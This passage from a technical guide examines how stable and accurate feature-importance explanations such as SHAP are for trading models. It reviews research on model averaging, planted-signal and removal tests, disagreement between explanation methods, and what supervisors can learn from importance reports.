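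Chance can still affect the ranking, because a different set of price moves in March might have produced another one. To measure this, the firm resamples whole days within each month and retrains the model on each resample. It should not divide the spread in the results by √25, because all 25 resamples come from the same month and add no information about other months. If this spread is also 0.20, the standard error of the change is about 0.28, so a change of 0.24 is unremarkable.

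A real difference between months does not necessarily mean that the model has learned something new. In a volatile month, the volatility feature takes more extreme values, so its SHAP values may be larger even if the model is the same. The firm can measure the effect of retraining by explaining the March and June models on the same market data, and the effect of market conditions by explaining the March model on data from each month.

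Rao and Rojas (2025), in *Predicting Market Troughs*, did only the second of these. Their model estimates each day's probability of being at or just before a low point in the S&P 500 index. They trained it on data up to June 2023, split the following two years into halves, and compared the SHAP rankings. The leading features were largely the same in both halves, and they conclude from this that the economic relationships had remained valid.

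The comparison cannot support that conclusion. It used one fixed model, and SHAP explains the model's forecasts without using the actual outcomes. If credit spreads had stopped predicting troughs the day after training ended, neither chart would have looked any different. The ranking could change only if the inputs changed. Retraining on later data or checking whether the forecasts became less accurate could reveal a change in the relationship, but each half contained only one trough, so either test would rest on little evidence.

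Rankings can also change over many retrainings even when the data contain no new relationship to learn. Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times on artificial data, adding 5% noise each time. The rank correlation with the first ranking fell to 0.65 by the tenth round and 0.18 by the 31st, then rose to 0.42 by the end. A firm that compares today's ranking with last year's needs to know how much retraining alone changes its rankings.

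### Averaging over models

Averaging the scores of many independently trained models reduces the influence of accidental early splits. The firm still trades with its original model, and only the explanation changes. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* proposes a version called DASH, which trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones and averages the SHAP values of up to 30 that differ most in the features they use. Averaging models that differed only in their random seed worked equally well on the paper's artificial data at a correlation of 0.9, and slightly less well on the tumour data.

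The number of models needed depends on how far apart two features are. If the average gap between their scores is Δ, and the gap has a standard deviation of σ across models, the average over M models puts them in the wrong order less than 5% of the time when

M ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

A gap of half a standard deviation requires 11 models, and a gap of a third requires 25. The gap between the perimeter and area of the tumour nuclei was only about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires about 120 models.

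Caraker and colleagues nevertheless report that the flip rate for this pair fell from 45% with single models to 30% with averages of 25, and to zero with averages of 50. They trained only 50 models in total, so the rate may have reached zero only because each average of 50 used the same models and was compared with itself. Averages of 25 drawn from the same 50 share many models, so the 30% is probably too low as well.

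Averaging scores across models cannot establish an order between two equally important features. Their average scores move closer together as the firm adds models, but chance still determines which is higher. The firm needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap by its standard error, σ/√M, and treat the pair as tied if the result is below 1.96. With only five models, the conventional threshold is 2.78, because five values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

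If a pair of features passes this test, their average order is probably right, but the next model may still reverse it. Suppose the result is 2 with 25 models. The average gap is then 2/√25, or 0.4 standard deviations. If the gaps are normally distributed, about 34% of individual models have the opposite order, and two models disagree on the order 45% of the time (the flip rate). Caraker and colleagues' guidance would call this pair stable, but that describes only the average order. A firm that wants to tell a supervisor that a ranking will survive the next retraining should look at the flip rate.

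### A procedure for a trading firm

The following procedure suits a model that the firm retrains often:

1. Group the features by meaning or correlation before looking at any scores. Fix the test period, the background sample and the importance measure.
2. Recalculate the scores of the deployed model several times. If they move noticeably, increase the number of repeats or the size of the background sample.
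3. Retrain five models on resampled days with new seeds, and discard any that predict clearly worse than the deployed model.
4. Use the five models to estimate the gaps and their spread, then calculate how many models the important comparisons need. If this is impractical, train 25 and declare the closest features tied.
5. Report the average score of each group and how often its rank changed. Within groups, report flip rates instead of an order, unless one feature leads in nearly every model.
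6. Report the deployed model's own scores separately.
7. Repeat the exercise on earlier, non-overlapping periods to see whether the groups keep their ranks.

The third step needs care with price data. DASH keeps models whose typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is within 5% of the best. In the running example, the best model explains 10% of the variation in price moves, but DASH could also keep a model that explains less than 1%. Such a model has learned almost nothing, so its ranking would only add noise. The firm should instead base the tolerance on explained variation, for example by requiring at least 9.5% here.

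Training 25 extra models every night may cost too much. The firm could run the full procedure for its annual validation and after material changes, keep the results, and check each night whether the new model's group scores fall within the range set by the original 25 models. This also gives the firm a fixed earlier version for comparison.

Caraker and colleagues offer model wording for disclosing an unstable ranking, which describes the affected features as "interchangeable contributors". That is reasonable for a statement about what the data support. It could mislead a supervisor about the deployed model, which may use only one of them. A disclosure for the example firm could cover both points:

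> We retrained the model 25 times on resampled trading days. Order-book imbalance was the most important group of features in all 25 models. Within that group, features A and B have a correlation of 0.95 and swapped places in 48% of model pairs, so their order is not a stable property of the strategy. The model in use on 3 March relied mainly on A.

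## Testing whether a ranking describes the model correctly

A ranking can stay the same every time the model is retrained and still be wrong. Impurity importance tends to place a continuous feature above an equally informative yes/no flag, and it will do so in all 25 retrained models because the fault lies in the measure, so averaging over models does not remove it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lists inaccuracy and instability as separate limitations of explanation techniques.

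Accuracy is harder to test than stability because a firm can compare 25 rankings with each other but doesn't know the features' true importance in its trading model. To test accuracy, it can build artificial data for which the true importance is known, remove highly ranked features from real data, or compare several importance measures.

### Planting a known signal

The most controlled test uses data in which the firm has decided which features affect the price. For the example share, the firm can take a month of real feature values, so that A and B stay as correlated and persistent as they are in the market, and replace only the price moves that followed. Each artificial move is A plus noise. The noise can come from real price moves on other days, which have realistic bursts and extremes. The firm scales it so that A explains 10% of the variation in the artificial moves. The firm then trains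 its usual kind of model on these data and scores the features in its usual way.

The measure passes if A ranks first and the trend, volatility and the random column score no higher than a set of shuffled columns. If a useless feature repeatedly ranks above A when the firm redraws the noise, either the model or the measure has failed. With a correlation of 0.95 between A and B, a model could learn to forecast 0.95B and still explain 9.0% of the variation. A chart that ranked B first would describe that model correctly but fail the test.

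To find out whether the measure or the trained model failed, the firm can apply the measure to a known formula instead. If the formula is 2A, a second input B has no effect on the output, so it should score zero. Shapley values pass this check when replacement values for an input are drawn independently of the other inputs, but not when they are drawn using the correlation between A and B.

Alonso-Robisco and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions*, ran the test on lending rather than trading. They generated data sets that resemble typical credit settings, choosing how the variables affected the outcome. They trained XGBoost and a deep neural network on the data, explained both models with SHAP and permutation importance, and calculated how closely each explanation matched the relationships they had built in. Their summary, *Should we trust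 the credit decisions provided by machine learning models*, reports that SHAP captured the relevant features better, but that the explanations could vary significantly with the data set and the model.

That is a reason to run the test on data like one's own, but only a weak reason to prefer SHAP for trading, because models fit noise when the signal is faint. In the earlier example of a model that relied partly on the random column, permutation importance would have matched a planted answer better than SHAP.

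Alonso-Robisco and Carbó consider synthetic data useful to supervisors as well as firms. A supervisor could give several firms the same artificial order-book data and compare their feature-importance reports with the correct ranking, which no firm would know in advance.

A validator learns more from a failure in this test than from a pass. If a measure misses a simple planted effect, the validator has little reason to trust it on a complicated one. A pass covers only effects of the form and strength that the firm planted, so the firm should also plant some difficult ones, such as the effect of a yes/no flag, of the product of imbalance and trend, or of a variable that matters only in the most volatile 1% of moments. Even then, the test shows how the measure performs on a model trained on artificial prices, and the deployed model may have learned effects that the firm did not plant.

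### Removing the top-ranked features

A removal test uses the real prices. If the top-ranked features matter, forecasts should get worse without them. In 2018 Sara Hooker and colleagues (not the Hooker who criticized permutation importance) proposed a version called *remove and retrain*, or ROAR. The firm removes the ten highest-ranked features, trains a new model on the rest, and measures its accuracy on later data. It then repeats the process many times, removing ten randomly chosen features instead.

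Suppose the full model explains 10% of the variation in price moves, and versions that each leave out ten randomly chosen features explain between 9.7% and 10%. If the version without the ten top-ranked features explains only 7%, the ranking passes the test. If it explains 9.8%, the ranking does no better than a random list.

Retraining avoids giving the model inputs unlike any in its training data, but near-duplicate features can make a correct ranking fail the test. Suppose A and B are near-duplicates, price moves depend on A + B, and the deployed model forecasts 2A, so a correct ranking puts A first. When the firm removes A and retrains, the new model uses B instead and still explains 9.75% of the variation. Removing all the imbalance features together avoids this problem but tests only the group's rank.

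The alternative is to keep the deployed model and overwrite the features. This tests the right model, but it can favour a measure that also overwrites features, as Chen and colleagues' loan experiment favoured independent Shapley values. A firm that uses independent Shapley values should avoid overwriting features with their averages, and could instead use values from a similar moment on another day.

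Neither version checks the order within the top ten, because the firm removes all ten together. Both also rely on average accuracy, which can hide rare effects. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often use explanations where they have no access to the underlying model. Without that access, a supervisor cannot retrain the model and would normally have to ask the firm to run the test.

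For neural networks, the weight-randomisation test is quicker but easier to pass.

### Comparing methods

Many practitioners run several methods and see whether they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the scores themselves could not be compared between methods.

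Krishna and colleagues built six measures of agreement from these answers. Suppose one method ranks A first, the trend second and volatility third for a forecast, while another ranks the trend first, A second and volatility third. The two lists share all three features, so their *feature agreement* is 1. Only volatility has the same position in both, so their *rank agreement* is one third. Two of the three pairs of features are in the same order in both lists, so their *pairwise rank agreement* is two thirds. Of the other three measures, one compares signs, one compares signs and positions together, and one is the correlation between the complete rankings.

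They then compared six methods, including LIME, a sampling version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, and integrated gradients:

| Data | What the models predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,937 criminal defendants, 7 features | Risk of reoffending | For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants |
| 1,000 German loan applicants, 20 features | Credit risk | Generally stronger disagreement than for the defendants |
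| News sentences, with words as features | Topic | Rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photographs | Object shown | LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over image regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 over pixels |

None of these data sets comes from a market. Disagreement increased with the number of features, which is discouraging for a trading model with 1,000 of them. Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. The comparison for the defendants used the top five of seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their entries on average.

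Two methods can rank a model's inputs differently and both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a model forecasts 2A plus the price trend, and at some moment A is 0.1 and the trend is 3. Plain gradients rank A first, because the forecast is twice as sensitive to A as to the trend. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero rank the trend first, because it contributes 3 to the forecast and A contributes 0.2. Such differences probably account for part of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured, since they found that plain gradients and integrated gradients consistently disagreed, and that the methods disagreed even about logistic regressions.

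Agreement between explanation methods can also be misleading. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed consistently, but SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, so the two share most of their faults. Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a model for both accuracy and agreement between explanation methods. This may make the model easier to explain, but the agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

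In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant. In 68% of the responses, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When KernelSHAP was one of the options in a disagreement, they chose it 66.7% of the time. The most common reasons for their choices were that one method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that one explanation matched the participant's intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

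Fourteen participants in a study by Krishna and colleagues had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The paper reports that 86% of practitioners used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but this percentage is based on 12 people out of 14.

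Choosing between charts by intuition is a particular problem in a validation report. A compliance officer who expects the strategy to trade on imbalance will prefer the chart with imbalance at the top, and will learn nothing unexpected from it. It is better to test the model where the charts differ. If volatility accounts for most of a forecast in one chart and none of it in another, the firm can change volatility, run the model again and see whether the forecast changes.

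### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this last step is sometimes unavoidable. Their theorem covers any attribution method that is linear and complete, such as SHAP or integrated gradients. Complete here means that the scores add up to the difference between the forecast and a reference. For moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, using these scores to infer how the model behaves can be no more accurate than random guessing, for instance when judging whether a small rise in a feature would raise or lower the forecast.

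A single feature is enough to show the difficulty. Take a reference of A = 0 and a current value of A = 2, and compare two models:

| Model | Forecast at A = 0 | Forecast at A = 2 | Attribution to A | Forecast at A = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.5 per unit of A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Rises by 1 per unit up to A = 1.5, then falls by 1 per unit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in both cases, but a little more buying interest raises one forecast and lowers the other. A validator therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether a spoofer could push the forecast up.

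The richness condition matters because the method works for a linear regression, where dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the reference gives the feature's weight, which describes its effect at every input. The method fails when a model can bend near the current input without changing the total. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in trading models, and a validator with evidence that a model is nearly linear could still draw conclusions from attributions. The theorem also applies to a single fixed model, unlike that of Caraker and colleagues, which depends on equally good models that rank features differently. Averaging over retrained models therefore does not avoid the problem.

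Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly. In the table, one extra run at A = 2.2 gives the answer. To check a whole month, a firm could sample 10,000 moments, raise A slightly at each and count how often the forecast falls.

Testing a model by varying its inputs requires a precise question, including what happens to feature B when feature A rises. Such tests also cannot cover every combination of features, since a model with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs alone. Importance scores are still useful for deciding which features to vary first.

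### A complex model that followed recent returns

A dispute over predicting the American stock market shows that knowing a model's inputs can fall far short of explaining its behaviour. In 2024, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou published a model that forecast the market's monthly return from 15 variables, such as the dividend-price ratio, inflation, credit spreads and the previous month's market return. They expanded these into as many as 12,000 *random features*, each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the 15 variables. In the most striking version, they trained a regression on only the previous 12 months and invested in proportion to its forecast.

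The strategy performed well on data from 1930 to 2020 that was not used to train it. Its information ratio (return beyond the market's, relative to risk) was about 0.3, and it cut its position before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou presented this as evidence for a "virtue of complexity" and wrote that the strategy had learned to sell before recessions.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, started from a piece of algebra. When a regression has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns it was trained on, here the last 12. The weights depend on how closely each past month's variables resemble today's. With thousands of random features, the resemblance between two months is approximately

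similarity = exp(−2 × distance²)

where the distance is between the two months' values of the 15 original variables. If the squared distance is 0.1, the similarity is 0.82, and if it is 0.5, the similarity is 0.37. (The final weights also take account of how similar the 12 months are to one another.)

Most of the 15 variables change slowly, so the months most like today are usually the latest ones. The forecast therefore gives the most weight to recent returns, which makes it a momentum strategy. When the variables are volatile, every past month is less similar to today, so all the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions. With decades of training data, the same method could base its forecasts on what followed similar months in the distant past, but here it has only 12 months of data.

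To check this account, Nagel built a momentum rule by hand. It gives the latest return a weight of 12/78, the one before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the weighted sum by the recent variance of the 15 variables. Controlling for this rule's returns removed about two thirds of the complex strategy's excess return, and the rest was statistically insignificant.

Nagel then altered the data in two ways. One was a planted signal: artificial returns in which rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learned from returns should have stopped betting on momentum. The other alteration randomly flipped the sign of each surprise in the 15 variables, which destroyed much of their predictive content but kept their persistence and their changes in volatility. The information ratios were:

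| Data | Model with 12,000 random features | Hand-built momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Returns with planted reversals | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Scrambled variables | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The model kept following momentum when momentum lost money, and it did almost as well with scrambled variables as with real ones. Its loss on planted reversals falls just short of statistical significance, but a model that had learned about reversals should have made a profit. The scrambling test is less conclusive because scrambling preserves volatility, and Nagel acknowledges that a nonlinear model might in principle find information in it.

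Kelly, Malamud and Zhou anticipated part of the objection. They found that their strategy earned significant returns beyond those of ordinary 12-month momentum, though that rule, unlike Nagel's, did not adjust for volatility. In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud reply that the recent criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings, and they discuss in detail how complex models learn from small samples. They also ran a placebo test in which they fed the model artificial variables with realistic persistence, and the strategy no longer worked. Nagel answers that these variables had constant volatility, so the test removed half of the mechanism it was supposed to rule out.

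Later work mostly disputes the original interpretation. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, attribute the strategy's timing ability to its correlation with the historical average return. They find that the strategy's forecasting power vanishes once the features are centred at zero. Over a 12-month window, the historical average is a simple momentum signal, so this explanation is close to Nagel's.

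*Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) is more favourable to random-feature models. These models can generally beat a forecast of zero if the regression shrinks its weights enough, and portfolios built this way outperformed a short-term reversal strategy. These results support complex models with strong shrinkage, whereas Nagel criticised a version with almost no shrinkage and does not claim that complexity is useless in general.

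### What the importance ranking showed

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou published an importance ranking of their model's 15 variables. They removed each variable in turn, retrained the model and recorded the loss of accuracy. Removing the previous month's market return had the largest effect, reducing the share of variation explained by 1.9 percentage points. Removing the return on long-term government bonds reduced it by 1.3 points, and removing the *default return*, which compares corporate with government bonds, reduced it by 0.8. These three variables also moved the most within a typical 12-month window. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou concluded that the model was good at using short-term fluctuations.

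Nagel's mechanism could produce the same ranking. The variables that move most within the window do most to determine which past months resemble the present, so removing them should change the weights most. A reviewer might have taken the market return's first place as a hint of momentum, but the chart could not show that the model was averaging 12 past returns. Eleven of those returns were not among the model's inputs and entered only as outcomes in the training data. Feature-importance measures, including SHAP, do not score such outcomes. Multiplying each past return by its weight would have attributed the forecast to training months instead, and explained it exactly with 12 numbers.

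Another chart by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou came closer to describing the model correctly. They varied one variable at a time and plotted the forecast, which is the kind of direct query that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The pattern was similar for all 15 variables, with forecasts positive at some values and near zero at others. They read this as the model switching between taking and avoiding risk. In hindsight, a similarity rule would also produce this pattern, because moving any variable far from its recent values makes every training month look unlike the present.

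High-frequency models are less exposed to this mechanism. Five trading days sampled once a second contain 117,000 moments, or 1,000 for each of the 117 features used by Aït-Sahalia and colleagues, while the market-timing model had 1,000 random features for each month of training data. A firm that forecasts daily or monthly returns from a short window is much closer to the market-timing model. Either kind of firm can use the test with planted reversals. For the example share, the firm would create artificial price moves in which high imbalance precedes a fall, retrain the model and check that it now sells when imbalance is high. The importance ranking could not show whether the model had learned the reversal, since imbalance should rank first whether the model buys or sells on it.

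## What a supervisor can conclude from an importance report

Even a stable ranking that describes the model correctly does not answer every question a supervisor has about what the algorithm does. The table covers the six supervisory questions in turn, assuming a ranking of this kind.

| Question | What an importance report can establish | Evidence that fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the signal? | Which groups of features matter most | Reruns with changed inputs, comparison with a simpler model |
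| What changed since the last version? | Whether a group gained or lost influence | Both versions' orders on the same recorded days |
| Can others manipulate the inputs? | Which exposed inputs the model relies on | Reruns on altered order books, pre-trade limits |
| Does it use information it should not? | Some strong leaks, but nothing about legality | Time-stamped data, purchase and access records, live accuracy |
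| How will it behave in unusual markets? | Very little | Stress tests, simulated markets, trading limits |
| Why did it send this order? | Which inputs moved the forecast | Exact replay, with and without the suspect input |

### Drivers and changes

Importance scores are most useful for checking a firm's description of its strategy, but they do not show the direction or shape of an input's effect. To find these, the firm can take a sample of moments from real market data, vary an input such as imbalance, rerun the model, and plot the forecasts separately for calm and volatile markets.

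The firm can also fit a small model to the large model's forecasts. If a regression on three inputs reproduces 90% of the variation in those forecasts, compliance staff can use it as a working description of the large model, and developers can concentrate on the moments when the two models differ enough to change an order. But the remaining 10% may still contain the behaviour that matters most in a crisis.

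Importance scores can exaggerate or hide a change between versions. The A + B and 2A models have very different scores, although their forecasts have a correlation of about 0.99. A model that has switched from buying to selling on high imbalance can have the same scores as before. A supervisor can avoid both errors by running the two versions over the same recorded days and comparing their orders.

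That comparison also shows differences that the correlation hides. If forecasts are normally distributed and the firm buys whenever the forecast is more than one standard deviation above zero, the 2A model would skip about one in ten of the A + B model's purchases. This hardly matters if the skipped purchases are scattered through the day, but a reviewer should look more closely if they cluster just before the market closes.

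### A model fed a spoofed order book

If an importance report ranks order-book imbalance first by a wide margin, the score is a warning that the forecast depends heavily on a quantity anyone can change without trading, by placing an order and cancelling it.

The AFM gives two reasons to take seriously the risk that someone could mislead a trading firm's algorithm. Trading firms use similar data and features, so a competitor may be able to work out how a rival's model will respond. A quantity such as imbalance may enter a model through ten combinations with other features, which makes it harder for the firm to notice the deception. A low score for imbalance alone should therefore reassure a supervisor only if the firm has also scored all the features that contain imbalance as one group.

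The importance score does not show how the algorithm will trade. In the earlier book, 900 shares are wanted and 300 are offered, so A is 0.5. Suppose the forecast is 0.8 basis points times A when the other features are at their averages. The forecast is then 0.4 basis points, and an algorithm that buys above 0.5 does nothing. If a spoofer now adds a buy order for 1,800 shares, A rises to 0.8 after a full second and the forecast rises to 0.64, so the algorithm buys.

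| Algorithm | Forecast after one second | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Buys above 0.5 | 0.64 | Buys |
| Same, but the forecast levels off once A passes 0.6 | 0.48 | Does nothing |
| Buys above 0.7 | 0.64 | Does nothing |
| Buys above 0.5, at most 100 shares a minute | 0.64 | Buys up to 100 shares |

If A rarely passes 0.6 in ordinary trading, all four algorithms could have almost the same importance report.

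The firm can test the algorithm directly by inserting an artificial order into a recorded book, recalculating every feature and rerunning the whole algorithm. Changing only A would be a mistake, because the same order also raises B by 0.03 and affects any feature that measures the depth of the book. By varying the order's size, the firm can find the smallest order that triggers a purchase. For the first algorithm in the table, that is just over 400 shares displayed for one second, which raises A to 0.625. The firm can repeat the test at thousands of recorded moments and report how often an order of that size would change the decision. A supervisor could compare this figure across versions of the model.

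The test assumes other traders would not react to the artificial order, so it does not measure the likely damage. RTS 6 requires firms to apply limits on the size, value and price of orders before sending them. These limits cap the damage from each order whatever the model computes.

Manipulators can also target inputs other than the order book. The AFM's *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026) warns that more and more models process news and social media, so a single fake report could in theory trigger hundreds of algorithms within seconds. An importance report that groups features by source would show whether a model relies on such feeds, which no test of the order book would reveal.

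### Information the model should not have

A feature with a strong leak will probably rank at the top of an importance report. Leaks are harder to find when the reviewer does not know what to look for.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models, including some that read X-rays, to rely on artificial clues such as a tag or a blurred background. They then tested whether explanations would expose the clue to someone who did not know about it. The explanations they tested were ineffective, especially for clues that are hard to see, such as the blur. Feature attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a clue when it did not.

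A list of named features is easier to check than a picture, so these results may be too pessimistic for trading. But a clock error in a data feed resembles the blur, because it can add a little future information to hundreds of features without making any one of them stand out. A better test is to rebuild the features using only the messages the firm had received by the time of each forecast. Any value that differs from the stored one needs an explanation. Live results are another check. If a model explained 30% of the variation in five-second returns in testing but explains 9% in live trading, leaked information is one of the first things to rule out.

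Importance scores cannot show whether the firm obtained its information lawfully. A feature built on inside information would have the same score if the information were public. To check that, a supervisor needs records of where the data came from, when they arrived and who had access to them.

### Unusual markets

A supervisor can learn little about a crash from a global ranking, but local scores for the most extreme forecasts can suggest which conditions to test. If a widening bid-ask spread accounts for the ten largest forecasts of the year, the firm should test what happens when the spread widens further.

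Replaying past crises tests the whole algorithm, including its order code, but the other traders in the recording cannot respond to the algorithm's orders, which is a serious gap. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a trading firm, and describes automated markets as tightly coupled, with complex interactions. In such a system, trouble can spread before anyone has time to intervene. A simulated market in which other algorithms respond would address the gap if their responses were realistic.

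Passing many tests gives only limited assurance about rare failures. Suppose an algorithm behaves properly in 300 scenarios drawn independently and at random from the conditions it will face. At 95% confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of scenarios). Scenarios the firm chose itself are not a random sample, so passing them justifies less confidence.

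Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite advice from insurance supervisors that an AI system should fail safely or hand over to a person if it is not reliable enough under new conditions. In trading over seconds or less, a person would usually be too slow to take over, so the firm has to automate the safe response, for example by cancelling all orders when the inputs leave the range seen in training. But if many market makers did this at once, there would be few orders left to trade against.

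### Explaining one order

After the spoofed purchase, SHAP with a background average of A = 0 would credit A with 0.64 basis points. Genuine buying interest accounts for 0.40 of that and the spoofer for 0.24, but the score does not separate them. If an investigator deletes the spoofer's order from the recorded book and reruns the algorithm, the forecast falls to 0.40 and the algorithm does not buy, so the investigator knows that the purchase depended on the false order.

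This is a form of *counterfactual explanation*, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define as the smallest change to the features that would change the output. Here, the algorithm would not have bought if A had been 0.62. It might also not have bought if the price had been falling, so one order can have several true counterfactual explanations. The investigator should specify which input to change.

To replay an order exactly, a firm needs the version of the model that was running, the model's inputs and the algorithm's state, such as its position and outstanding orders. If the replay does not reproduce the original order, the firm has not explained that order, even if the importance chart looks plausible.

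### How people use explanations

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw how the model, a linear regression, calculated its predictions, while others saw it as a black box. Those who saw the workings of a model with only two features were better at predicting its output. But participants who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, probably because of information overload.

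The study's participants were not model validators, and it dealt with apartments, which are more familiar than order books. A validator can still take the easy precaution of examining the model's strangest forecasts before looking at the importance chart.

Professional training does not remove the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197 more. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

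Research on supervisors relies more on interviews than on experiments. In *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues interviewed staff at three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities about consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering. The banks and the supervisors disagreed about how much an explanation should cover. Kuiper and colleagues recommend distinguishing between explaining a model and explaining the wider system around it. The same distinction applies to trading, where the wider system includes the code that turns a model's forecasts into orders. The study was small and preliminary, and it did not test whether explanations helped supervisors reach correct conclusions.

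In *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, Borch and Min (2022) analysed how a trading firm tried to explain the predictions its deep neural network system acted on. The effort was partly anthropomorphic (treating the system as if it were human) and partly technomorphic (thinking in a machine's terms). They compare the relationship between people and the system to companionship between species. The study describes how people look for an explanation but does not measure whether the explanation is right. If a developer tells a supervisor that a network "became nervous" before a sell-off, the supervisor should ask which inputs changed and whether the network still sells without those changes.

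According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, feature importance and SHAP were the most common explanation methods in the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. In that survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attribute the partial understanding to firms' use of models from outside suppliers.

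The latest edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), suggests that this dependence has grown. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Among respondents, 34% were concerned about limited transparency into external systems. The 196 firms included banks and insurers as well as investment firms, and the respondents differed between editions, so these figures are of little use for judging trading models that a firm builds itself. They are more relevant to a firm that buys its signals from a vendor, because it may be unable to retrain or even rerun the model.

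### Orders or explanations

The Dutch firms' position that supervisors should judge an algorithm by its orders has strengths. An algorithm affects other traders through its orders. A supervisor can obtain them from the exchange as well as from the firm, and the firm cannot choose among several versions of them.

The AFM replied that when an algorithm seems to cause disorderly trading, its behaviour needs an explanation so that someone can judge whether the trading was legitimate. Suppose two algorithms each cancel 95% of their buy orders within a second. Their records may look similar at first, but one is a market maker that withdraws its quotes whenever its price forecast changes, while the other cancels as soon as its orders have pushed up the price at which it wants to sell.

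An investigator would look for those conditions in the code and confirm them by replay. An importance chart for the price forecast would add little, so a supervisor can accept the AFM's argument without having to use SHAP. A policy learned by reinforcement learning is harder to investigate because the condition is not written in the code. The AFM thinks such an algorithm would probably learn to manipulate the market if that were profitable. The best evidence would come from running the policy in a simulated market where manipulation is profitable and watching what it does.

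Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey made the case for outcome-based supervision in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020). They argued that financial rules, which date from an earlier era of data analysis, will probably fall short as deep learning spreads. One of their main worries was that firms would come to rely on similar models and data. A single firm's importance report cannot show this, because its reliance on imbalance may look sensible by itself. A supervisor who collected reports from twenty firms could look for shared inputs, then run their algorithms through the same scenario to see whether they all sell at once.

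Both sides support testing behaviour, and the AFM suggests a greater focus on realistic, standardised test environments. But the AFM also wants an explanation of the cause when something goes wrong.

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) helps explain why a general-purpose importance report is a weak supervisory tool. It models a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a firm's algorithm and whose aims differ from the firm's. The paper concludes that regulating an algorithm's average behaviour, for example with standard explanation tools, is generally inefficient, and that the regulator does better by examining the specific point on which its interests and the firm's diverge. It supports this with data on consumer lending. In trading, one such point is an order pattern that earns the firm money by misleading others, and a supervisor could test for that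 pattern directly.

In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl call for measures before and after deployment. They consider existing safeguards obsolete and inadequate for the added complexity of AI trading. The paper was written when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. ESMA's 2026 briefing has since addressed some of the uncertainty about how existing rules apply to AI.

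### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin rejects the choice between orders and after-the-fact explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate when the inputs are meaningful, structured features. In one of her examples, a few rules based mainly on age and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool.

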